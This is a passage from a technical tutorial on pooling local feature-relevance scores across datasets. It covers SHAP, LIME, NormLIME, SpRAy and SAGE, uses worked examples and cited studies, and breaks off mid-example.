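If the explanation method has the conservation property, this total is also the sum of all the relevance scores $R_{i,n}$ in the dataset. Numbers can be added in any order. The analyst can therefore divide the features into groups $I$ and the data points into groups $G$, and add up the scores in each combination:

$$R_{I,G} = \sum_{n \in G} \sum_{i \in I} R_{i,n} , \qquad \sum_{G} \sum_{I} R_{I,G} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x_n) .$$

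Conservation holds for any grouping in which each feature belongs to exactly one feature group and each data point to exactly one data group, because every score then enters exactly one pooled score. If a laboratory value belonged to both "blood tests" and "kidney tests", its relevance would count twice and the total would be wrong. When the scores measure differences from a baseline $x'$, they add up to $\sum_n f(x_n) - N f(x')$ instead.

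Dividing $R_{I,G}$ by the number of data points in $G$ gives the average contribution of the feature group. These averages add up to the average output for $G$, and they can be compared fairly between data groups of different sizes.

Take the model $f = 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3$ with a baseline of zero. The three features receive $2x_1$, $-x_2$ and $x_3$:

| Data group | Input | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Output |
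|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1, 1, 0)$ | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | $(2, 1, 1)$ | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | $(-1, 0, 2)$ | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | $(-2, 1, 1)$ | −4 | −1 | 1 | −4 |
| **Sum for A** | | **6** | **−2** | **1** | **5** |
| **Sum for B** | | **−6** | **−1** | **3** | **−4** |
| **Sum for all** | | **0** | **−3** | **4** | **1** |

If the analyst puts $x_2$ and $x_3$ into one feature group, its pooled score is $-1$ for A and $2$ for B. The four pooled scores, including $6$ and $-6$ for $x_1$, still add up to $1$. The average contributions of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in A are $3$, $-1$ and $0.5$, which add up to the average output for A, $2.5$.

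### The strength of concrete

Samek and colleagues illustrate pooling with a small neural network that predicts the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. They sort the data points into three clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar points, and divide the features into age and composition. This reduces the explanation of the whole dataset to six pooled scores.

Age and most of the other features that distinguished the clusters tended to lower the predicted strength. In one cluster, however, composition raised it. Samek and colleagues concluded that the network associates a typical age and composition with strong concrete, and unusually high or low values with weak concrete.

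To draw that conclusion, the analyst needs to know the typical age in each cluster as well as the pooled scores. A negative score for age means that the ages in a cluster lowered the predicted strength, but clusters of very young and very old concrete could both have one.

Pooling features can also hide opposing effects. In one prediction that Samek and colleagues explain separately, a low cement content reduced the predicted strength, while a large amount of blast furnace slag, a by-product of iron-making, partly offset this. If cement had a relevance of $-5$ and slag $3$, a single score for composition would be only $-2$.

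### Signed and absolute averages

In the four-point example, $x_1$ has a total relevance of $0$, the smallest of the three features, even though no other feature had a larger effect on any of the four predictions. It added $6$ to the outputs in group A and subtracted $6$ from those in group B, so its contributions cancelled.

The mean absolute relevance ignores the signs:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} |R_{i,n}| .$$

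The average absolute relevance is $3$ for $x_1$, $0.75$ for $x_2$ and $1$ for $x_3$, so $x_1$ moves from last place to first. The signed averages, $0$, $-0.75$ and $1$, show how much each feature adds to the average output of $0.25$. The absolute averages show how far each feature typically moves a prediction, in either direction. They add up to $4.75$, which doesn't correspond to any output of the model.

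The order of adding and taking absolute values also matters. Suppose the analyst wants one score for $x_2$ and $x_3$ together. Adding their relevance within each data point gives $-1$, $0$, $2$ and $0$, with a mean absolute value of $0.75$. Averaging each feature's absolute relevance first and then adding gives $0.75 + 1 = 1.75$. The first result measures the joint effect of the two features, and the second measures how active they are separately. For signed scores, averaging and adding give the same result in either order.

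Cancellation depends on which output the analyst explains. Suppose groups A and B belong to opposite classes, and the score for B's class is $-f$. If the analyst explains each data point's own class, the relevance of $x_1$ in group B changes from $-6$ to $6$, and its total over both groups becomes $12$. A feature that separates the classes well can therefore have a signed average near zero when the analyst explains the same class's logit for every data point, but a large one when the analyst explains each data point's own class.

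The signed average also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the average data point, the signed average over the whole dataset is zero for every feature of a linear model, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Similarly, SHAP scores start from the average prediction, so the scores of all features together add up to zero over the data that define this average. Signed SHAP averages can still describe a subgroup, such as patients over 70, but they are a poor way to rank features over the whole dataset.

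### Mean absolute SHAP

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), a preprint of *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), made it practical to pool SHAP scores for models built from decision trees. Its algorithm, TreeExplainer, uses the structure of the trees to compute the scores exactly. The paper estimates that, for a kidney disease dataset with 10,745 hospital visits and 333 features, methods that treat the model as a black box would need almost two days of processor time for the basic scores and more than three years for scores for pairs of features.

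One of their models used 79 features of 14,407 people to predict the risk of death. By combining the individual explanations, the researchers found risk factors that were rare but had a large effect. A ranking by mean absolute relevance can miss these. For example, a feature that adds $4$ to the output for 1% of people and nothing for the rest has a mean absolute relevance of $0.04$, so it ranks below a feature that adds $0.1$ for everyone.

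The SHAP software nevertheless ranks features this way by default. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten people who develop machine-learning models, and all ten used such rankings in their work. Some already knew that the rankings could overlook rare but influential features. The researchers proposed three further summaries:

| Summary | How to compute it | What it can find |
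|---|---|---|
| Range | highest score minus lowest score | features with a large effect on at least a few data points |
| Typical range | 95th percentile minus 5th percentile | features with a large effect on a sizeable group |
| Frequency in the top three | share of data points for which the feature has one of the three largest absolute scores | features that often matter most |

They compared the summaries on a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain, the profit from selling assets, had the third-highest mean absolute relevance, but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours were in the top three for 34%, although their mean absolute relevance was lower, at $0.43$ compared with $0.73$. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute relevance but second by range because a few people had extremely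 large losses.

The range can depend on a single unusual record. In a mortality model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. Okeson and colleagues inferred that the white cell count matters for a larger group of people, while a few outliers may explain the large range for red cells.

Seven of the ten developers then examined one of these two models, first with the default ranking and then with all four. Five of them planned to investigate features whose position changed between rankings. One looked into blood pressure because of its position in the top-three ranking and noticed patients with a diastolic pressure below 20, which is probably a missing or mistyped value. The developers became less certain about what the model had learned, as the researchers had hoped, but they worried that comparing rankings would take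 too long. The study had few participants and didn't measure whether their conclusions became more accurate, so it is better evidence of how people use these rankings than of how much the extra ones help.

None of these summaries shows whether a feature makes the model more accurate. A model that has fitted noise may rely heavily on a useless feature, which will then have a high mean absolute relevance. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proposes SAGE, a separate method that defines a feature's importance by its predictive power.

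### Correcting for frequency

Every row of a table has a value in every column, but most words in a collection of texts are missing from most documents. A word's total relevance therefore depends heavily on how often it occurs.

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, studied this problem with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs near one input and uses the weights as relevance scores. The usual global score for a word was the square root of its summed absolute relevance. The square root compresses the scores but doesn't change their order, so a common word can still win through many tiny contributions. Suppose three words have these scores:

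| Word | Occurrences | Absolute relevance each time | Square root of sum | Average per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 |
| "awful" | 50 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| a rare misspelling | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The word "the" ranks first when relevance is summed. Averaging relevance per occurrence moves it to last place, but ranks a word that occurs only once above "awful". Van der Linden and colleagues also note that averaging assumes a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. If a word is decisive for sports articles and irrelevant elsewhere, its occurrences in other articles will lower its average.

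Their second alternative starts from the square-root score and reduces it for words whose relevance is spread over many classes. It measures the spread by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the word's importance that comes from documents the model assigned to class $c$. The word with the lowest entropy keeps its full score and the word with the highest entropy gets zero. If "the" is equally important in positive and negative reviews and the other two words occur only in negative ones, the scores become $0$, $5$ and $0.8$, so "awful" now ranks first.

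Van der Linden and colleagues tested the rankings on a sentiment classifier and a classifier with many document classes by removing the highest-ranked words from the texts and measuring how the predictions changed. Their alternatives reflected the models' behaviour better than the usual LIME score. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) report in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that the average per occurrence did best for two classes.

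Mor and colleagues worked with Anchor, a method that marks a word as an anchor if the prediction usually stays the same when other words in the document change but this word stays. Most words were anchors for at most one class, so their entropy was already low and the entropy correction made little difference. The researchers instead estimated how many anchors were mistakes. They assume that an anchor is genuine with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise just a word drawn at random from the non-anchors. If $a$ is a word's share of all anchors and $p$ its share of all non-anchors, then

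$$a = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha) p , \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{a - (1 - \alpha) p}{\alpha} ,$$

where $q$ is the word's estimated share of the genuine anchors.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, suppose "the" makes up 5% of the anchors and 6% of the non-anchors, while "Christmas" makes up 4% of the anchors and 0.1% of the non-anchors. The corrected shares are 4% for "the" and 7.9% for "Christmas", so "Christmas" now ranks higher. A word that occurs once in thousands of documents still gets a very small share, which avoids the weakness of the average per occurrence.

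"Christmas" was one of the words that most strongly led a model to classify toy reviews as spam. In that example, removing the top words by the corrected ranking lowered the predicted probability more than removing the top words by sum or by average. Anchor has to test each word of each document many times, and the original software took almost two days for 10,000 documents. Mor and colleagues made the computation up to 30 times faster with little loss of quality.

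Documents also differ in their total relevance. Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, give each LIME weight more influence if it makes up a large share of its explanation. If $E_i$ is the set of explanations that use feature $i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|E_i|} \sum_{n \in E_i} \frac{|R_{i,n}|}{\sum_j |R_{j,n}|} \, |R_{i,n}| .$$

A weight of $2$ counts as $1$ if the absolute weights in its explanation add up to $4$, but only as $0.2$ if they add up to $20$. An analyst can also compute the score separately for each predicted class.

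Ahern and colleagues asked 83 people with graduate degrees which of four pictures best highlighted the pixels that distinguish a handwritten digit from other digits. NormLIME's pictures received 939 of the 1,660 votes, compared with 438 for ordinary LIME and 283 for two gradient methods combined. The votes show which pictures matched people's idea of a digit, but the network may rely on other pixels.

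The next table applies several of these summaries to the four-point example and gives the question each one answers. For the averages over occurrences, a feature counts as absent where its relevance is zero.

| Summary | Question | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average | How much does the feature add to the average output? | 0 | −0.75 | 1 |
| Mean absolute relevance | How far does it typically move a prediction? | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |
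| Absolute average per occurrence | How far does it move a prediction when present? | 3 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average share of absolute relevance | How large is its part of a typical explanation? | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| NormLIME score | How strong and how dominant is it when present? | 1.92 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Range | How much does its contribution differ between data points? | 8 | 1 | 2 |

### Relevance inside and outside an object

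For photographs, the feature groups can be regions instead of columns. The outside-inside ratio of Bach and colleagues, which is higher when a model relies more on the background, is an example. These are some of the values they found for the Fisher vector model and the neural network:

| Class | Fisher vector model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
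| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Over all 20 classes, the ratio averaged 0.43 for the Fisher vector model and 0.30 for the network. The difference comes largely from a few classes, such as boats, aeroplanes and birds. The network had the higher ratio in eight classes, including chairs and sofas. So it still used backgrounds, and for indoor furniture it relied on them about as much as the Fisher vector model did.

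The ratio compares average relevance per pixel, so the background can hold most of the relevance even when the ratio is low. If a boat's box covers 20% of a picture and the ratio is 0.28, the background's total relevance is proportional to $0.28 \times 0.8 = 0.224$ and the boat's to $0.2$, so the background accounts for 53% of the relevance. If the box covers 60% of the picture, the same ratio gives the background only 16%. Measuring how much of the logit comes from the background requires comparing the total relevance inside and outside the box.

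Negative relevance can also distort the ratio. In a picture of sheep, the Fisher vector model gave positive relevance to the grass and negative relevance to a person's face. If two such background regions cancelled exactly, the ratio would be zero even though both affected the output. In some pictures of boats, the boat itself had negative relevance because it hid part of the water.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) avoids this cancellation by averaging only over pixels with positive relevance. The new ratio compares how strong the evidence is where there is any, but is a poor measure of how much of the background the model uses. Suppose all 100 pixels inside a box have a relevance of $1$, while outside it 100 pixels have a relevance of $1$ and 900 have none. The original ratio is $0.1$, but the positive-only ratio is $1$ because it leaves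 out the 900 irrelevant pixels.

Ratios from different datasets are also hard to compare. Bach and colleagues found higher values on ImageNet than on PASCAL VOC, and noticed that many ImageNet boxes cover much less of the object, so the parts outside the box count as background. Within ImageNet, where the boxes were the same for every model, GoogLeNet relied less on the background than two shallower networks.

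### Predicting failures in radio networks

Pooled relevance can also help engineers decide which inputs a model needs. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (Papry, Spinnato and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict whether a 5G radio link will fail within the next day. The inputs were four days of measurements from both the link and nearby weather stations, and fixed properties of the sites. The data came from the mobile operator Turkcell and covered an urban and a rural area.

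The researchers computed SHAP scores, added up each feature's scores over the four days and averaged the sums over many predictions. Their formula allows signed or absolute scores. They chose signed scores because they included only failures that the model had predicted correctly, so a positive score always meant evidence for the right answer. Leaving out normal days also kept them from dominating the average, since failures made up only 0.3% of the rural data and 0.06% of the urban data.

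In a model that combines a transformer with a graph network, two features accounted for almost 86% of the importance: the number of seconds the link was unavailable (average score $0.488$) and a count of transmission errors ($0.314$). Weather and the fixed site properties scored close to zero, so Papry and colleagues removed them, along with the parts of the model that processed them, and trained the smaller model from scratch. They did the same with an LSTM, an older design, but kept some of its weather features because those scored higher in that model.

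The table shows the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most failures and raises few false alarms. Its maximum is 1.

| Model | Parameters | F1, rural | F1, urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with graph network | 13,400 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Simplified transformer | 5,800 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | 154,700 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Simplified LSTM | 11,000 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The simplified transformer did better without any weather data, which is stronger evidence than the low relevance scores alone. Averaging relevance over correctly predicted failures could not have shown whether weather affected false alarms or missed failures. Weather may still affect radio links, since the link measurements may already reflect its effects. The simplified transformer also lost its graph network, which may explain part of the improvement. For the LSTM, the gains were small compared with the variation between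 test periods, but removing about 93% of its parameters did not make it less accurate.

They also tested the ranking by adding features to the simplified transformer one at a time, starting with the most relevant. With the top two, the model reached 96% of its full F1 score in the rural area but only 67% in the urban area, where it needed more of the weaker features.

### Reducing time-series data

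*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) presents drXAI, a method that uses a fast classifier to select data for a slower one. drXAI trains the fast classifier on the full data and computes relevance scores for a sample of the training set. It then ranks the channels, such as the separate sensors in a recording, or the stretches of time within a single channel. The slower classifier trains only on the selected parts.

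drXAI computes two rankings. The first uses the size of the signed average, which favours features with a consistent effect. The second uses mean absolute relevance, which favours active features whatever their sign. In each ranking, it cuts the list where the scores begin to level off, and it keeps only the features that pass both cuts.

Requiring both could remove an important feature. In the four-point example, $x_1$ has the highest mean absolute relevance but a signed average of zero, so it would fail the first cut. The risk is smaller in drXAI because each score explains the model's prediction for its own series, so a channel that helps identify several classes can have positive relevance for all of them.

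To test the selection, Serramazza and colleagues generated series with 40 channels, only 20 of which carried information about the class. They computed relevance either by ablation, which replaces one channel and measures the change in output, or by sampled Shapley values. Their baseline was either a series of zeros or the average of the class averages. The table also includes ECP, an existing method that selects channels by the distance between class averages. Each accuracy is the mean over three classifiers trained on the selected channels.

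| Selection method | Informative channels kept | Uninformative channels kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, average series | 19 | 0 | 73.5% |
| Shapley values, average series | 9 | 0 | 65.8% |
| Ablation, zeros | 4 | 0 | 58.6% |
| Shapley values, zeros | 2 | 0 | 55.5% |
| ECP | 12 | 17 | 63.4% |

No version of drXAI kept an uninformative channel, but most missed many informative ones. With ablation, changing the baseline from zeros to an average series raised the number of informative channels kept from 4 to 19. Ablation scores need not add up to the model's output, but ranking channels doesn't require that.

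On four real datasets with many channels, the three classifiers averaged 66.5% accuracy with all the data. With Shapley values and the average series, drXAI removed 82% of the channels and accuracy rose to 69.2%. ECP reached 69.7% but removed only 65%. The advantage of the average series was less consistent on these datasets, since ablation reached 68.9% with zeros and 66.5% with the average series.

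Removing data helped most with long recordings. On five collections of sounds, such as whale calls and city noise, the versions of drXAI removed between 73% and 89% of the data. ConvTran is a transformer whose computing requirements grow with the square of the recording's length. It ran out of graphics card memory when training on the full city recordings, but it could train on the reduced ones. On four collections where ConvTran could use all the data, drXAI cut the total time about tenfold at similar accuracy, including the time to train the fast classifier and compute the relevance scores.

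## When average relevance misleads

An average heatmap can look unlike any of the heatmaps that went into it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* describes a network that recognises ships. Its individual heatmaps concentrate on the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, but the average over all ships highlights the centre of the picture.

### Grouping explanations with SpRAy

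The same paper introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the explanations before anyone summarises them. The analyst first computes a relevance map for every picture of a class, usually with LRP. The analyst then shrinks the maps to one small size and normalises them, for instance by blurring and standardising, so that slight shifts in position or intensity matter less. A clustering algorithm groups similar maps, and a person looks at each group to work out what its maps have in common.

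The clustering step treats the maps as a network in which similar maps have strong links. Let $W$ be the table of similarities between maps, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvalues of $L = D - W$ indicate how many groups there are. Suppose two heatmaps highlight a horse and two highlight a corner, with a similarity of $1$ within each pair and $0.1$ between the pairs. The eigenvalues are $0$, $0.4$, $2.2$ and $2.2$. The large jump from $0.4$ to $2.2$ suggests two groups, and the signs in the eigenvector for $0.4$, $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, separate them. If all four maps had a similarity of $1$ to one another, the eigenvalues would be $0$, $4$, $4$ and $4$, which suggests a single group.

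Samek and colleagues applied SpRAy to the network that predicts concrete strength. They mapped the explanations with t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar points close together. In one region of the map, the network predicted high strength because of a high cement content. In another, it predicted low strength because the concrete was young. The pooled analysis of the same network had combined all the ingredients into one score, so it could not single out cement. An analyst can also use SpRAy's groups as the data groups in the pooling formula. The analyst should then pool the original relevance scores, because the normalised ones no longer add up to the output.

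### The copyright tag and the aeroplane borders

The copyright tags in the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection of 9,963 pictures went unnoticed for almost a decade. According to Samek and colleagues, the Fisher vector model that relied on these tags performed best in a prestigious competition. They describe the discovery by Bach and colleagues as rather accidental.

SpRAy later separated this model's heatmaps for horses into four groups. In one group, the heat lay on the horse and its rider. In another, it lay on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, it lay on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other, probably because scaling pictures of different shapes to the same size puts the tag in different places. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag. To check that the tag affected the output, the researchers cut it out of horse pictures,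 which weakened the model's decision considerably, and pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

The researchers already knew about the tag, so this result shows that SpRAy can recover a known problem. Their finding about aeroplanes is stronger evidence of SpRAy's value. The neural network accepts only square pictures, so a program had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and SpRAy revealed a group of heatmaps that highlighted the padding. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

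A person can compare the eigenvalues class by class when there are 20 classes, but this is impractical for a collection as large as ImageNet. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) therefore uses the eigenvectors to draw a map of the explanations for each class. It also ranks the classes by how clearly their groups separate, so a person can start with the most suspicious ones.

*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three free programs for this kind of analysis, first presented in a 2021 preprint. Zennit computes the relevance scores and lets the analyst choose a different LRP rule for each type of layer. CoRelAy runs the normalisation, clustering and mapping, and stores intermediate results so that the analyst can try another number of groups without starting again. ViRelAy is a web application that displays each picture with its heatmap, group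 and position on the map.

The programs save much of the work, but a person still has to recognise what is wrong with a group. SpRAy also depends on the model's different strategies producing different heatmaps. If a network recognises some handwritten digits by their shape and others by their colour, the heatmaps may highlight the digit in both cases. Delzer and Bender had trouble with SpRAy when they tried to label shortcuts automatically.

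### Features that carry the same information

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every record, such as a temperature stored in two columns, and are $1$ in half of the records and $-1$ in the other half. The three models below give the same output for every record, but their mean absolute relevance, measured from zero, is different:

| Model | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Both features added first |
|---|---|---|---|
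| $f = x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each row correctly describes its own model, but the first row does not show that $x_2$ contains no useful information. No test on the existing data can distinguish the three models, so which one an analyst gets may depend on chance in training. The last column is the same for all three because adding the two scores within each record before taking the absolute value removes the arbitrary division of credit between the features. Pooling strongly correlated features in this way is often safer than ranking them separately.

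*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines what happens when an analyst retrains the same kind of model from a different random seed. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable SHAP rankings in 68%. In their example, a credit model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Across 20 training runs, either feature could rank first about half the time.

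They also proved that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the model it explains, a stable one stays the same after retraining, and a complete one has no ties. If two equally good models use the features in opposite orders, a faithful ranking must change with the model, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same without contradicting either model has to tie the features, so it isn't complete.

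The size of the problem depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, so when two features are correlated, the one that the first tree happens to use gets much of the credit. In a simplified version of this process, it gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much as the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation, or about 5 times as much at $\rho = 0.9$. In a random forest, whose trees do not depend on one another, this ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

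Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP scores of many retrained models and reporting ties. If the true difference between two features' scores is $\Delta$, and the difference varies between models with standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of models needed is about

$$M = 2.71 \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} .$$

If the variation is normally distributed, this leaves about a 5% chance of ranking the two features in the wrong order. For $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, it requires 25 models. The result describes what models trained this way tend to use. If a hospital has deployed one model and needs to know which columns that model uses, the model's own ranking is the relevant one, even though it is unstable.

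### Baselines and absent features

Changing the baseline can change how features rank, as well as their individual scores. For example, a model might compute $0.02 \times \text{age} + 0.5 \times \text{admissions}$ for three patients aged 60, 65 and 70 who have had 0, 1 and 2 earlier admissions, respectively. With a baseline of zero, the mean absolute relevance is $1.3$ for age and $0.5$ for admissions. With the average patient as the baseline, it is $0.07$ for age and $0.33$ for admissions. Age adds a similar amount to every patient's score, between $1.2$ and $1.4$, so most of its relevance disappears when the baseline is the average patient.

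SHAP compares each prediction with the average over a background dataset, so changing some of the data can change the scores of unrelated records. *VARSHAP* (2025) shows this with two artificial sets of patients. The outcome was $x_1 + 0.2x_2$ for everyone in the first set, but one group in the second followed a different rule. For a patient outside this group, with both features equal to zero, the SHAP score of $x_2$ changed from positive to negative. The paper treats this as a flaw in SHAP. The change can also be seen as correct, because the average patient had changed and the researchers had trained a new model on each dataset. Even so, an analyst comparing SHAP rankings from two hospitals needs to use the same background data for both.

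How SHAP fills in absent features matters most when features are correlated. In the example with two equal columns, if SHAP draws absent values from the whole dataset, $x_1$ gets all the credit for $f = x_1$. If it draws only values consistent with the known features, as in its original definition, the two columns share the credit equally for all three models in the table. This makes the ranking stable, but the scores no longer show that $f = x_1$ does not use $x_2$.

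### Contribution, accuracy and cause

"Important" can mean that a feature contributes a lot to the model's outputs, that the model would be less accurate without it, or that changing it in the world would change the outcome. Relevance pooling measures the first of these. Suppose the correct answer is $x_1$, but a model has learned $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_2$ is noise. The two features are independent, and each is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$. Each has a mean absolute relevance of $1$, although $x_2$ only makes the predictions worse.

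Permutation importance measures how much the model's error rises when the analyst shuffles one column, which breaks that column's connection to the rest of the record. Here, shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error from $1$ to $3$, while shuffling $x_2$ leaves it at $1$, so the importance is $2$ for $x_1$ and $0$ for $x_2$.

SAGE, the method of Covert and colleagues, also measures the effect on accuracy, but it considers every combination of features. Let $f_S$ be the model's average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and let $\ell$ be the loss, a measure of error such as the squared difference. The predictive power of $S$ is

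$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\varnothing, y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_S(x_S), y)] ,$$

the reduction in average loss compared with knowing no features. SAGE divides the total $v$ among the features with Shapley values. In the example, $v$ is $0$ with no features, $1$ with $x_1$ alone, $-1$ with $x_2$ alone and $0$ with both. The SAGE values are therefore $1$ for $x_1$ and $-1$ for $x_2$, which correctly marks the second feature as harmful.

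SAGE can be seen as a form of relevance pooling, because its values equal the average of SHAP scores that explain the reduction in loss for each data point. Covert and colleagues found that computing SAGE values directly takes 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than computing these SHAP scores for every data point and averaging them.

For correlated features, the choice of measure affects the answer again. The next table returns to the two equal columns and assumes that they also equal the correct answer $y$. Each cell gives the importance of $x_1$, then that of $x_2$:

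| Measure | $f = x_1$ | $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute relevance from zero | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Loss after removing the feature and retraining | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| SAGE, absent values consistent with known ones | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SAGE, absent values drawn independently | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Removing one column and retraining doesn't worsen the model's performance, because the other column can replace it. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with consistent values, which gives credit to $x_2$ even if the model never uses it. They say this may be desirable, but *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) considers it a fault and adds that it gives so many features non-zero scores that the explanation becomes unwieldy. The SAGE program draws absent values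 independently because consistent ones are hard to generate, so its results are closer to the last row.

A high SAGE value is not a reason to select a feature for a smaller model either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who showed that the mathematical properties of Shapley values do not guarantee a good selection. Two features in the table share the credit equally, but a smaller model needs only one of them.

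None of these measures shows what would happen if someone changed the feature in the world. Suppose $x_1$ is a thermometer reading and $x_2$ is the patient's actual temperature. For the model $f = x_1$, the reading gets all the relevance and all the permutation importance, but cooling the thermometer wouldn't help the patient. For a model that uses health records to predict the risk of death, Samek and colleagues similarly warn that unobserved influences and measurement errors make it difficult to use such explanations to infer what causes death.

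### What the impossibility results rule out

People also use relevance scores to predict how a model's output would change if a feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at this task. The theorem covers every method that satisfies conservation and linearity. Conservation here means that the scores add up to the model's output minus the average baseline output. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

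The reason is easy to see with a single feature, because conservation requires its relevance to be $f(x) - f(x')$. Suppose two models both output $0$ at the input $x = 0$ and $-3$ at the baseline $x' = 1$, but near the input one computes $x$ and the other $-x$. The feature has a relevance of $3$ in both, although increasing it slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The proof extends this to many features by changing the model outside the region of interest so that the score takes any desired value.

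Bilodeau and colleagues describe the task as a test between two possible behaviours of the model, such as rising and falling. For any rule based only on the relevance score,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1 ,$$

where the two terms are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for each behaviour, over all models under consideration. A coin flip already achieves $0.5 + 0.5$.

The theorem requires the baseline to include values outside the small region that the question is about, and the possible models to include enough piecewise linear functions. Neural networks normally meet the second condition, but linear models don't. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conservation and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are mistaken when they describe the result as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

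The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods could work better on trained networks. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output tended to rise and whether it changed much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing when predicting these results in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of all zeros was generally worse than one with each feature at its minimum.

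The researchers suggest evaluating the model at many nearby inputs instead. In one example, an analyst wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 evaluations would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

### Whether averaging avoids the problem

The theorem is about one input. Bilodeau and colleagues also obtained average-case results, but those average over models, not data points, so they do not directly apply to relevance pooling. By definition, pooled relevance measures how much a feature contributes to the outputs in a dataset, relative to a stated baseline.

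Averaging relevance scores does not by itself show how a model's output would change if a feature changed. SHAP scores for a finite dataset depend only on the model's outputs at a finite number of points, which are the records themselves and points that combine values from different records. Two flexible models can agree at all these points and slope in opposite directions between them. Both models then have the same SHAP scores, and therefore the same averages and rankings.

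The individual scores can still contain information that an average discards. In a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's SHAP score equals its function's value minus a constant. If the data cover the feature's range densely enough, plotting the scores against the feature's values therefore shows where the function rises and falls, which a mean absolute score cannot show.

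Pooled relevance can even fail to show whether a model uses a feature at all. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model whose output clearly depends on a feature that has a SHAP score of zero for every real data point. A smaller example works too. Suppose the only four records, all equally common, are $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the model is

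$$f = x_1 (1 - 4x_2^2) .$$

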